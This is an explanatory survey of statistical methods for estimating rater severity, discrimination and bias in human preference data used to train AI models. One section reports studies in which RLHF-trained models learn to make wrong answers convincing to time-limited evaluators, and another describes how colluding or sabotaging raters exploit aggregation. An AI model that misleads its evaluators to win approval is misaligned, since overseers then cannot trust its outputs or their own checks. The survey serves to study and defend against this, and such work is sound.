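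This conclusion is plausible, but good fit is weak evidence for it. The most severe rater found almost no harm, and someone who clicked "no" nearly every time without reading would also fit the model fairly well. The model also assumes that the six questions measure a single quality, and they didn't seem to.

Fit is a poor test for guessing when the outputs are similar in quality. Suppose that output quality has a standard deviation of 1 and that a typical output has an even chance of approval. A rater who flips a coin would have an infit of about 1.4, which is inside the broader range. If the outputs varied twice as much, the coin-flipper's infit would be above 2. A developer who wants to catch guessers with this method therefore has to include some clearly good outputs and some clearly bad ones.

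### Why raters must share outputs

Suppose one team of raters gives its outputs an average of 5 and another team gives different outputs an average of 6. The second team may have had better outputs or more lenient raters, and the developer can't tell which from the ratings alone. In the formula, adding 1 to the quality of all the second team's outputs and 1 to the severity of all its raters leaves every prediction unchanged. To separate the two, the developer needs links between the teams, such as a few outputs that both rate or a rater who works on both.

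Large datasets can lack such links. The full set of marks from the UK physicians' exam was connected, because examiners took part in several sittings and worked with different colleagues. But the marks from just two consecutive sittings split into 19 groups with no examiner or candidate in common, so examiners' severity couldn't be compared across groups. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, adds that the accuracy of such comparisons depends heavily on how many raters and tasks are shared.

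Kennedy and colleagues planned the links between raters in advance. Each rater judged 26 comments, six from a small reference set that many people rated and 20 from a larger pool in which each comment went to four people. Nearly a quarter of the work therefore went into comments whose main purpose was to connect the raters. A preference dataset has no such links if only one person sees each comparison and no output appears twice.

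### Correcting the ratings of OpenAI's summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) tests how the correction affects a real comparison of AI models. The data came from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage of the important points and overall quality. The comparison included summaries from 17 versions of language models, summaries written by humans, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

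The dataset contains 6,312 ratings, but it is unclear how many summaries they cover, because the paper gives 639 as the number of summaries in one place and as the number of articles in another. If there were 639 summaries, they would have an average of about ten ratings each, which seems inconsistent with the statement that many had only one rater. If there were 639 articles with 19 summaries each, there would be 12,141 summaries, nearly twice the number of ratings. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on.

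For the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated, weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for factual accuracy. Raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but most of them gave so many 7s that they would often have matched by chance.

Raters differed clearly in the model's estimates. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale for many of the summarizers, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single this rater out for closer examination. They measure this tendency, called centrality, by the standard deviation of the thresholds. One sentence in the paper links centrality to narrow spacing instead, but the formula supports the measure they use. They suggest that developers flag the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure and give them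 feedback, though in a large pool this rule always flags someone, even if every rater is good.

The correction also changed which summarizer came out on top:

- By average score, the best language model was T5, a model trained on news summaries. Another model trained on news summaries came second, and a model trained with human feedback on Reddit summaries came third.
- Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted an item response model that ignores who gave each rating. The model trained with human feedback moved up to second place, just behind T5.
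- With severity and centrality included, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and above the human-written summaries. T5 and the second news model came next.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say that the raw scores misrepresent how good the models are. They may be right, but the change in ranking doesn't show that the corrected ranking is more accurate, because they had no independent measure of quality to compare the two rankings with. One way to get such a measure would be to set aside some raters and see whether the raw or the corrected scores better predict which summaries those raters prefer.

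There are also reasons to doubt that severity caused the change. If most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, a severe rater lowered every summarizer's average by a similar amount, and correcting for that should hardly affect the ranking. Part of the change appeared even in the second analysis, which included no information about raters.

The way Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model may explain some of the rest. They couldn't estimate a single model for all the summarizers, so they fitted one for each. Each model has its own zero point, as happens when two teams of raters share no outputs, and they don't explain how they aligned the zero points. They call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. I would trust the results more as a description of the raters than as a ranking of the summarizers.

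### Severity is only part of the problem

Even a perfect correction for severity would leave much of the error. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analyzed five years of essay marking and estimated that raters typically moved an essay's grade by 2 points on a 50-point scale, and that one essay in ten was at least 5 points from the grade it deserved. Most of this error came from unreliable marking rather than from steady harshness or leniency.

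Severity may also change from week to week or from topic to topic. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) lets each rater's severity drift gradually over time. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models' severity depended on whom a comment attacked. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily than predicted. A correction that subtracts one number per rater would leave such biases in the scores.

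The standard model also assumes that severe and lenient raters are equally good at telling better outputs from worse ones, as Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025) point out in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*. Newer versions add a discrimination parameter for each rater, which measures how sharply the rater's judgments follow real differences in quality. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) discusses several of these models and the assumptions they still make. For preference labels, discrimination matters more than severity.

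### What carries over to comparisons

When one rater compares two outputs, the rater's severity cancels out. If output A has a quality of 0.5 and output B a quality of −0.5, the lenient rater from the first example approves A 82% of the time and B 62%, and the severe rater approves A 38% of the time and B 18%. When either rater approves only one of the two outputs, that output is A 73% of the time, exactly what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a quality difference of 1.

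Discrimination doesn't cancel. If $a_j$ is the discrimination of rater $j$, the log-odds that this rater approves an output are $a_j\theta-\delta-\rho_j$. Subtracting B's log-odds from A's removes both the severity and the difficulty of the question, which leaves

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_A-\theta_B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A rater with a discrimination of 2 prefers the better output 88% of the time when the quality difference is 1, compared with 73% for a rater with a discrimination of 1 and 55% for a rater with a discrimination of 0.2. A rater with a discrimination of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative discrimination tends to prefer the worse output.

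This is a good reason to collect comparisons instead of scores, but severity cancels only if the same person judges both outputs and is equally severe toward each. If a developer has different people score A and B and treats the higher score as the preference, the full difference in their severity affects the result. A rater who is harsh only about long replies will pick the shorter one more often, and the formula has no term for that bias.

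Habits in using the scale also matter again when raters record how strongly they prefer an output. One person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", and raters differ in how readily they call a tie. (PEBS corrects for each rater's use of the scale in reward models.)

The developer has to estimate discrimination from the labels, which takes a fair amount of data. Suppose we already knew every output's quality, and the two outputs in every comparison differed in quality by 1. After 50 comparisons, the estimate for a rater with a discrimination of 1 would have a margin of error of about 0.6, so we couldn't tell this rater from one with half the discrimination. After 500, the margin would be about 0.2.

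In practice, the developer has to estimate the outputs' qualities as well as the raters' discrimination. Doubling every rater's discrimination and halving every difference in quality leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average discrimination to 1. Raters also need to judge overlapping sets of outputs, because otherwise a rater who happens to get only close comparisons may look like one who can't tell good outputs from bad.

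### Models that include difficulty

The Dawid–Skene model doesn't allow for an item's difficulty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), addressed this with GLAD, a model for items with two possible labels. It infers the correct labels, the raters' skill and the items' difficulty all at once, without an answer key:

$$P(\text{rater }i\text{ is right about item }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

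Here $\alpha_i$ is the rater's skill and $\beta_j$ is the item's ease, which is always positive. A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 60% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2, and every rater's accuracy approaches chance as ease approaches 0.

GLAD's formula is nearly the same as the formula for comparisons. The rater's skill corresponds to discrimination, and the ease of a comparison corresponds to the size of the quality difference. But GLAD estimates the ease of every item separately, while a model with quality scores can estimate the difficulty of a comparison from the two outputs' results in other comparisons.

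A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows why difficulty matters. Fifty raters labeled 1,000 items, and everyone was right about the easy half. On the hard half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. (The paper says there were 25 good raters for every bad one, but then a majority vote would almost never be wrong. The error rates fit the opposite ratio.)

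The easy items make the bad raters look better than they are. Averaged over the easy and hard halves, bad raters are right 77% of the time and good ones 97.5%. With the usual logarithmic weights, a good rater's vote then counts as much as three bad ones. On the hard items, where the raters disagree, it should count as much as 18 bad ones.

Whitehill and colleagues designed this simulation to highlight the difference, and the gains on real data were smaller. They had 20 raters judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs were Duchenne smiles. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs, while a majority vote matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. But Dawid–Skene did worse than a majority vote in Li and Yu's test on nearly the same number of photographs of such smiles, so allowing for each photograph's difficulty may have helped GLAD.

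Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combined these ideas into a more general model:

$$P(\text{right})=\lambda_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\sigma\big(\delta_i(\alpha_j-\beta_i)\big)$$

In this version, $\alpha_j$ is the ability of rater $j$ and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$. The parameter $\delta_i$ measures how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones, and $\lambda_i$ is the chance of getting it right by guessing. Because the model subtracts difficulty from ability, it can represent trick questions, on which raters do worse than chance. If $\lambda_i$ is 0 and $\delta_i$ is 1, a rater with an ability of 1 is right only 12% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 3. In GLAD, a rater with positive skill never does worse than chance.

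Han and colleagues compared 18 versions of this model on two datasets. In one dataset, five dentists had each judged whether about 4,000 X-rays showed early tooth decay. The researchers tested each version by fitting it to the real ratings, using it to simulate new ones and checking whether the two sets looked alike. Dawid–Skene reproduced how often each dentist said "yes", but not how the yeses were spread over the X-rays. It predicted too little agreement between dentists because many real X-rays are easy for nearly everyone.

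According to the paper, three versions passed, all of which included difficulty. But by the usual 5% standard, only the simplest passed both checks, the one that adds only difficulty to Dawid–Skene. These tests show that a model with difficulty describes the votes better, but not that it finds more of the right answers.

The model worked better for the dentists when each had separate error rates for healthy and decayed teeth. Han and colleagues recommend giving each rater a single ability when the two labels have no natural order, as when people say which of two products they prefer. A single ability suits preference labels, unless the developer wants to detect raters who always choose the option on the left.

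### Unseen categories and rater discrimination

Lawrence DeCarlo's model joins the unseen categories of a latent-class model to the idea of rater discrimination. DeCarlo (2008), in *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring*, applied it to exams from ETS, a large American testing organization. The model assumes that each essay belongs to a true category, such as poor, fair or good. The rater gets a noisy impression of that category and turns the impression into a score by comparing it with a set of personal cut-offs. If the categories are numbered from 0 and $\xi$ is the true one, then

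$$P(\text{score}\le k)=F(c_{jk}-a_j\xi)$$

where $c_{jk}$ is rater $j$'s cut-off between scores $k$ and $k+1$, $a_j$ is the rater's discrimination, and $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as $\sigma$.

Suppose essays are poor, fair or good, and a rater's cut-offs lie halfway between adjacent categories. A rater with a discrimination of 4 correctly scores 88% of the poor essays, 76% of the fair ones and 88% of the good ones. With a discrimination of 1, the figures drop to 62%, 24% and 62%. If the first rater becomes more severe and raises both cut-offs by 2, they score half of the fair essays as poor, even though they perceive the essays as clearly as before.

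Describing raters this way takes much less data than estimating a full confusion matrix. On an eight-point scale, DeCarlo's model needs seven cut-offs and one discrimination per rater instead of 56 error rates. But it assumes that a rater is equally good at telling apart each pair of neighboring categories. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) relaxes this assumption, allowing a rater to be good at separating poor work from fair but bad at separating good from excellent.

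DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, added a second level, in which the true categories of a student's essays depend on the student's ability. This guards against treating every rating as independent evidence of ability, a mistake that is also easy to make with AI models. If 100 people rate the same ten replies from a chatbot, we learn a lot about those replies but not much about the chatbot, which might have done better or worse on ten other requests. Treating each rating as independent evidence would make our estimate of the chatbot's quality look far more certain than it is. In a two-level model, extra raters make the scores of the ten replies more certain, but only extra replies can make up for having so few.

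In *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses*, Zhou simulated the model and recovered the raters' true characteristics very well when every rater scored everything, and reasonably well when each rater scored only part of the work in a planned, overlapping design. The model needs fewer parameters per rater than the Dawid–Skene model only when the scale has more than two labels. With two labels, it needs one cut-off and one discrimination for each rater, which is as many parameters as Dawid–Skene needs.

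## When do these models pick the wrong raters?

Latent-class and item response models estimate reliability from agreement, so they can rank the worst raters highest when raters agree for some reason other than being right.

### Two raters with the same mistake

In the earlier example, three raters compare 1,000 pairs of replies. Rater 1 is right 90% of the time, and raters 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time. Raters 2 and 3 might not err independently, perhaps because both ask the same chatbot or both like long answers. If they make the same choice on 95% of pairs, rater 1 still agrees with each of them on 58% of pairs.

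Rescaled as before, the three agreement rates are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.90, so the three-rater formula gives

$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.16\times0.16}{0.90}=0.028,\qquad (2p_2-1)^2=\frac{0.16\times0.90}{0.16}=0.90$$

This puts rater 1's estimated accuracy at about 58% and the other two raters' at about 97%. A developer who trusted these estimates would dismiss rater 1, the only good rater.

The model's inferred answers are also unreliable. When raters 2 and 3 agree and rater 1 dissents, the model gives a 99.9% probability that rater 1 is wrong, but rater 1 is right in 85% of those cases. The inferred answers are right on 62% of all pairs, the same as a majority vote, while following rater 1 alone would be right on 90%. Collecting more pairs makes the model's wrong estimates more precise but does not correct them.

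Much weaker correlation between raters' errors can cause the same problem. If raters 2 and 3 erred independently, they would agree on 52% of pairs. If they agree on 58%, the formula gives all three raters an accuracy of 70%, even though rater 1 is 30 points more accurate than the other two. If they agree more often than that, it ranks rater 1 last.

### What tests of fit can detect

In this example, a developer would not catch the error by checking whether the fitted model reproduces the labels. The wrong accuracies predict that all three raters agree on 55.5% of pairs and that rater 1 is outvoted on 39.5%, and both figures match the labels exactly. Three raters provide just enough information to estimate three accuracies, with none left to test the model's assumptions.

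A fourth rater makes it possible to test whether the raters err independently. Suppose rater 4 is right 80% of the time and errs independently. On the rescaled measure, rater 4's agreement is 0.48 with rater 1 and 0.12 with each of raters 2 and 3. If everyone erred independently, dividing the four raters into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' agreements would give the same result for any pairing, because each product would contain all four accuracies once.

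| Pairing | Product of rescaled agreements |
|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.16 × 0.12 = 0.019 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.16 × 0.12 = 0.019 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.48 × 0.90 = 0.432 |

The last product is more than 20 times the others, so some raters must share errors. But we can't tell which from the agreement rates. The rates fit equally well if raters 2 and 3 are excellent, while raters 1 and 4 are barely better than chance and tend to make the same mistakes.

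A few well-chosen gold items can show the developer which raters to trust. On about 28% of pairs, raters 1 and 4 choose one reply and raters 2 and 3 choose the other. Raters 1 and 4 are right on 96% of these pairs, so establishing the correct answer for five of them would almost always be enough.

Gold items reveal a shared habit only if the habit leads to wrong answers on enough of them. If the longer reply is correct in 80% of the items, a rater who always picks the longer reply scores 80%. The Dawid–Skene model can also fail a test of fit even when raters share no such habit, because easy items make everyone agree more than the model predicts, as happened with the dentists in Han and colleagues' study.

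### Length, formatting and tone

Raters who never communicate can still share a bias. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They told language models to write either like an authority or like someone unfamiliar with the topic, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

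The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive replies than in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious replies. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgments are an imperfect standard. Still, ordinary screening seems unlikely to remove this bias. For a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues accepted only people with a 100% approval rating, and these raters passed over 97% of attention checks by giving a lower score to a reply written for a different request.

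More recent studies find that ratings also correlate with length and formatting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 participants in PRISM. Length, formatting and refusal language predicted ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities the PRISM survey asked about, such as factuality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of votes on a French site where users compare two anonymous replies.

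These correlations don't prove that raters are wrong, because a longer reply may be better. *JudgmentBench* tested the effect of length more directly. Fifty-one practicing lawyers compared legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality, and preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time. The better documents tended to be longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse document to reverse which one was longer.

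The researchers estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without length, the lawyers would have picked the better document only about 56% of the time. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. They also caution that good legal work may need more words to cover exceptions. Still, these lawyers had a median of ten years' experience, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent raters from relying on length.

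One remedy is to include the suspected habit in the model. For comparisons, this means adding a term for length to the formula with discrimination:

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_A-\theta_B)+b_j(\ell_A-\ell_B)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of a reply and $b_j$ is rater $j$'s preference for long ones. Two raters who agree only because both like long replies will then have a high $b_j$ instead of a high discrimination. But the developer has to guess which feature matters, and $b_j$ doesn't show whether a rater is biased toward length or has a good reason to prefer longer replies. *What Wins a Vote?* describes the same difficulty in an earlier analysis of LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking but couldn't show whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality.

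### Raters who follow the same AI

AI assistance can make raters agree much more. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people chose labels for quotations. All five agreed 8% of the time without help, and 38% of the time when a GPT model's suggestions were already highlighted. A latent-class model would treat all the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, whether or not the suggestions were right.

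*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors to test whether experts would notice bad suggestions. Twelve people with teaching experience scored twelve educational videos on ten criteria, first alone and then after seeing an AI's scores and reasons. Agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The experts' scores also moved 0.14 points closer to the reference scores on a five-point scale, but the researcher who set those reference scores had read the AI's comments. When the references were based only on the experts' unaided scores, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points.

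The planted errors changed the AI's original score by at least two points. The experts disagreed with only 44% of these errors, despite a warning that the AI could be wrong. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. But they seldom revised their own scores, so they usually didn't adopt the errors they failed to object to.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model was unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and they chose its wrong answer more than half the time. The paper calls this overreliance, but there is no sign that people did worse on those questions than they would have alone. This is still a problem for models that estimate rater reliability,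 because raters who might have made different mistakes now make the same one.

Some kinds of assistance don't have this effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI debate or only search results checked facts about as accurately as raters without help, whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that the raters may have ignored the help.

A simple precaution is to ask raters for their own answer before showing them a model's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Raters for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from text, saw a model's labels only after recording their own. The model sometimes caught things the raters had missed, so a developer could estimate reliability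 from the first answers and still use the corrected ones for training. This doesn't help with raters who secretly consult a chatbot before giving their first answer.

### Teams under the same conditions

A whole team might share a bias because of its working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no measured effect. Most of the evidence that such work is stressful comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from comparing chatbot replies.

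They do show how such an effect would reach a reward model. If 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting reply, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47 in favor of that reply. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score difference of 0.12.

A correlation between raters also means that they provide less information than their number suggests. For equal teams of $n$ raters who each give one label, the usual correction divides the number of raters by

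$$D=1+(n-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between teammates' labels. With 1,000 raters in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters count as only about 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 for illustration, and they note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. Even at 0.01, the 1,000 raters would count as about 334.

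Their proposed audit would check whether preferences shift as raters spend longer on the job or see more disturbing prompts, and whether several raters' preferences shift at once. Outsiders can't run this part because it requires companies' private records. The pilot study they propose for public models would test only whether their measures of emotional style work, not whether stress affects labels.

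A developer could also give the same comparisons to several teams. This would show whether the teams differed, but not which team was right, and it would not detect any bias that all the teams shared.

### When the AI knows more than its raters

One video in the study by Dong and colleagues placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. Working alone, all twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI detected the error. A method that learns only from agreement would treat the experts' answer as correct and lower its reliability estimate for any rater who got it right.

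Training on human approval can make such cases a larger share of the remaining mistakes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper on using AI for safety research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such training concentrates an AI's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 of them easy to spot and 20 hard. Raters catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 74 in all. If training removes the errors they caught, 8 easy and 18 hard ones remain. The model is much better, but the same raters would now catch only about 35% of its errors. On gold items based on the old model's mistakes, they would still catch 74%.

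*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests.

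The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests, which imitated how people tended to check code. The table compares the raters before and after the model's training:

| Task | Accepted wrong outputs: before | After | All errors by raters: before | After |
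|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, specialized reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained, raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although its outputs were hardly more often correct. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setup, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The raters didn't seem to be trying less hard either, since the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs could pass all their tests.

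At these error rates, a majority vote can stop helping. If each of three raters independently has a 46.7% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority accepts it 45% of the time. If that chance is 70.2%, the majority accepts it 79% of the time.

It is much less clear that ordinary RLHF caused the change. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the training setup. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. In the programming task, the code also cut short about a third of the prompts.

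Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the other changes in place, accuracy improved much more when they restored the missing information than when they left the passages cut. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two setups, and they accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead.

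With the passages still cut, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as it earned higher rewards. The original study is therefore weak evidence about how often RLHF produces misleading models, but better evidence about raters, who did have the passages. When a model learns to sound right to someone who can't check, most people with only a few minutes to check get worse at judging it.

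*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language, but this doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

The remedy is to keep collecting new gold items from the current model's outputs and have people with more time or expertise establish the answers. Wen and colleagues could measure their raters' errors only because three to five people without a time limit had already settled each reading question. This stops working when even experts with unlimited time make the same mistake as the raters. For such cases, Bowkis and colleagues discuss training on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to harder ones, or breaking a hard judgment into parts that people can check. They consider both approaches unsolved for the research tasks that concern them.

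### Too few labels per rater

Luck can make even independent raters look better or worse than they are. Suppose 1,000 raters are each right 75% of the time, and a developer scores each of them on ten comparisons. About 56 will get all ten right, and about 78 will get no more than five right. A developer who promoted the first group and dismissed the second would be separating equally accurate raters by chance.

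One remedy is a prior, a larger version of the imaginary answers that Snow and colleagues added to every rater's record. Suppose each rater starts with 20 imaginary answers, 15 of them right to match the group's typical accuracy. A rater who then gets ten out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 25/30, or 83%, and one who gets five out of ten has 20/30, or 67%. The prior matters less as real labels accumulate, so a rater who gets 180 out of 200 has an estimated accuracy of 89%, close to the raw score of 90%.

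The right strength for the prior depends on how much raters' true accuracies vary. A prior of twenty imaginary items suits a group whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If everyone were equally good, scores on ten items would still have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a spread of that size is no evidence of a real difference. A prior also makes estimates for exceptional newcomers too low, and it barely corrects for errors that raters share. Even with the prior, the estimates for raters 2 and 3 in the opening example would still be 97% after 1,000 pairs.

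Real datasets can be this sparse. PRISM's participants had a median of six conversations. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people cared about features such as length, but could estimate each person's preferences only poorly. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11 points. People's written comments were useful, since those who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings. With so few labels per person, a developer may learn more by asking raters what they want than by inferring it from the labels.

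### Raters who copy or sabotage

Copying is an extreme form of shared error. Suppose five honest raters are each right 75% of the time, and one person runs two more accounts that click at random but always match each other. The Dawid–Skene model fits these labels better by treating the copied clicks as the truth and the honest raters as guessing than by doing the reverse. Each comparison's labels are on average about 1.6 times as probable under the wrong explanation, and this ratio multiplies with every comparison.

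A saboteur can also build a good record and then exploit it. A rater who answers correctly on 95% of comparisons and lies only on the 5% that mention a particular product will have an estimated accuracy of about 95%. With the usual logarithmic weights, this rater narrowly outvotes two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time, including on the comparisons the saboteur lies about.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes a method for detecting colluding raters from a table of how often each pair of raters agrees. If honest raters err independently, their confusion matrices determine all of their agreement rates, which gives their part of the table a simple mathematical structure. Colluders' agreement rates with each other may not fit this structure. The method uses this difference to divide the raters into two groups, then combines the suspected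 group's labels into a single vote.

The table alone doesn't show which group is honest. The developer has to know of one trustworthy rater or assume that most raters are honest. The method also needs more than $K^2$ honest raters for $K$ possible labels, which means at least five for a choice between two outputs and at least 65 for an eight-point scale. It assumes the adversaries can't see the honest raters' answers.

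It also assumes honest raters don't share errors. If most raters honestly prefer long replies and a few read more carefully, a developer who assumes the majority is trustworthy may treat the careful readers as adversaries.

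## Is a rater who disagrees unreliable, or of a different opinion?

Every model described so far assumes that each comparison has one right answer, or that each output has one true quality. That makes sense for the question about red wine on a wool carpet, but much less for a wedding toast, where one guest wants jokes and another wants to cry. If there is no single right answer, a rater's "accuracy" only measures how closely their taste matches other people's.

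### How a one-truth model treats a minority

Suppose ten raters compare 100 pairs of wedding toasts. In 60 pairs, one toast is plainly better and everyone picks it. In the other 40, one toast is funny and the other is sentimental. Seven raters always prefer the funny one and three always prefer the sentimental one. Each rater would make the same choices again next week.

A latent-class model with one accuracy per rater will label the funny toast correct in all 40 contested pairs, because then only three raters made mistakes instead of seven. Its accuracy estimates will be 100% for the seven and 60% for the three. With Li and Yu's milder weights, $2p-1$, each majority vote counts as 1 and each minority vote as 0.2, so the minority's share of the weight falls from 30% to 8%. In a reward model trained with these weights, the funny toast's reward would exceed the sentimental one's by 2.5 instead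 of 0.85. With the usual logarithmic weights, the minority's votes would have no effect.

The 60% doesn't reflect how carefully these three people read. A distracted rater who shares the majority's taste but clicks at random on four pairs in five would get the same estimate. If the developer had hired seven people who like sentimental toasts and three who like funny ones, the scores would be reversed.

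If the three raters were each 60% accurate and erred independently, any two of them would agree on 52% of pairs. They agree on all 100, which is a sign that at least one of those assumptions is wrong. But raters who copy each other or share a mistake would also agree this often, so agreement alone isn't enough to decide whether to distrust them.

### The case that disagreement is mostly error

Two people with identical tastes will still sometimes disagree if each is inconsistent. Suppose everyone picks reply A from a certain pair with probability $p$. The chance that one person makes the same choice twice is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is also the chance that two people agree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own preference 68% of the time, and the early RLHF studies found agreement of 63% to 77%. Momentary error alone could therefore produce about as much disagreement as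 those studies found, though this is only a possibility because the figures come from different tasks.

Many disagreements also disappear when people talk them over. The OpenAI researchers who compared summaries agreed about 95% of the time after discussion, which would be unlikely if they had firm differences of taste.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) accept that people can reasonably disagree about subjective questions, but deny that this makes every answer equally valid. Whatever the subject, some raters will be tired or will find the instructions confusing. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study before a developer interprets any remaining disagreement as opinion.

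### The case that disagreement is information

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. In one example, someone asks a friend if everything is OK, and the friend answers, "I'm just mad at my agent." Careful readers could take that as a yes or a no. Plank counts slips of attention as errors but acknowledges that separating them from real variation is an unsolved problem.

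Preference data offers some support for this view. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three of the researchers classified the causes of 50 split comparisons from each of two datasets, allowing several causes for each comparison. Length played a part in 38% of the splits in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Errors in the replies, which some raters may have missed or not minded, played a part in only 14% and 24%. But a split over length doesn't show that each rater consistently prefers longer or shorter replies, because the same rater might have chosen differently on another day.

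Majority voting can also produce inconsistent labels from consistent raters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two posts that contain the same offensive phrase but are labeled by different groups. If most of one group object to the phrase and most of the other do not, the majority labels contradict each other even though no rater changed their mind.

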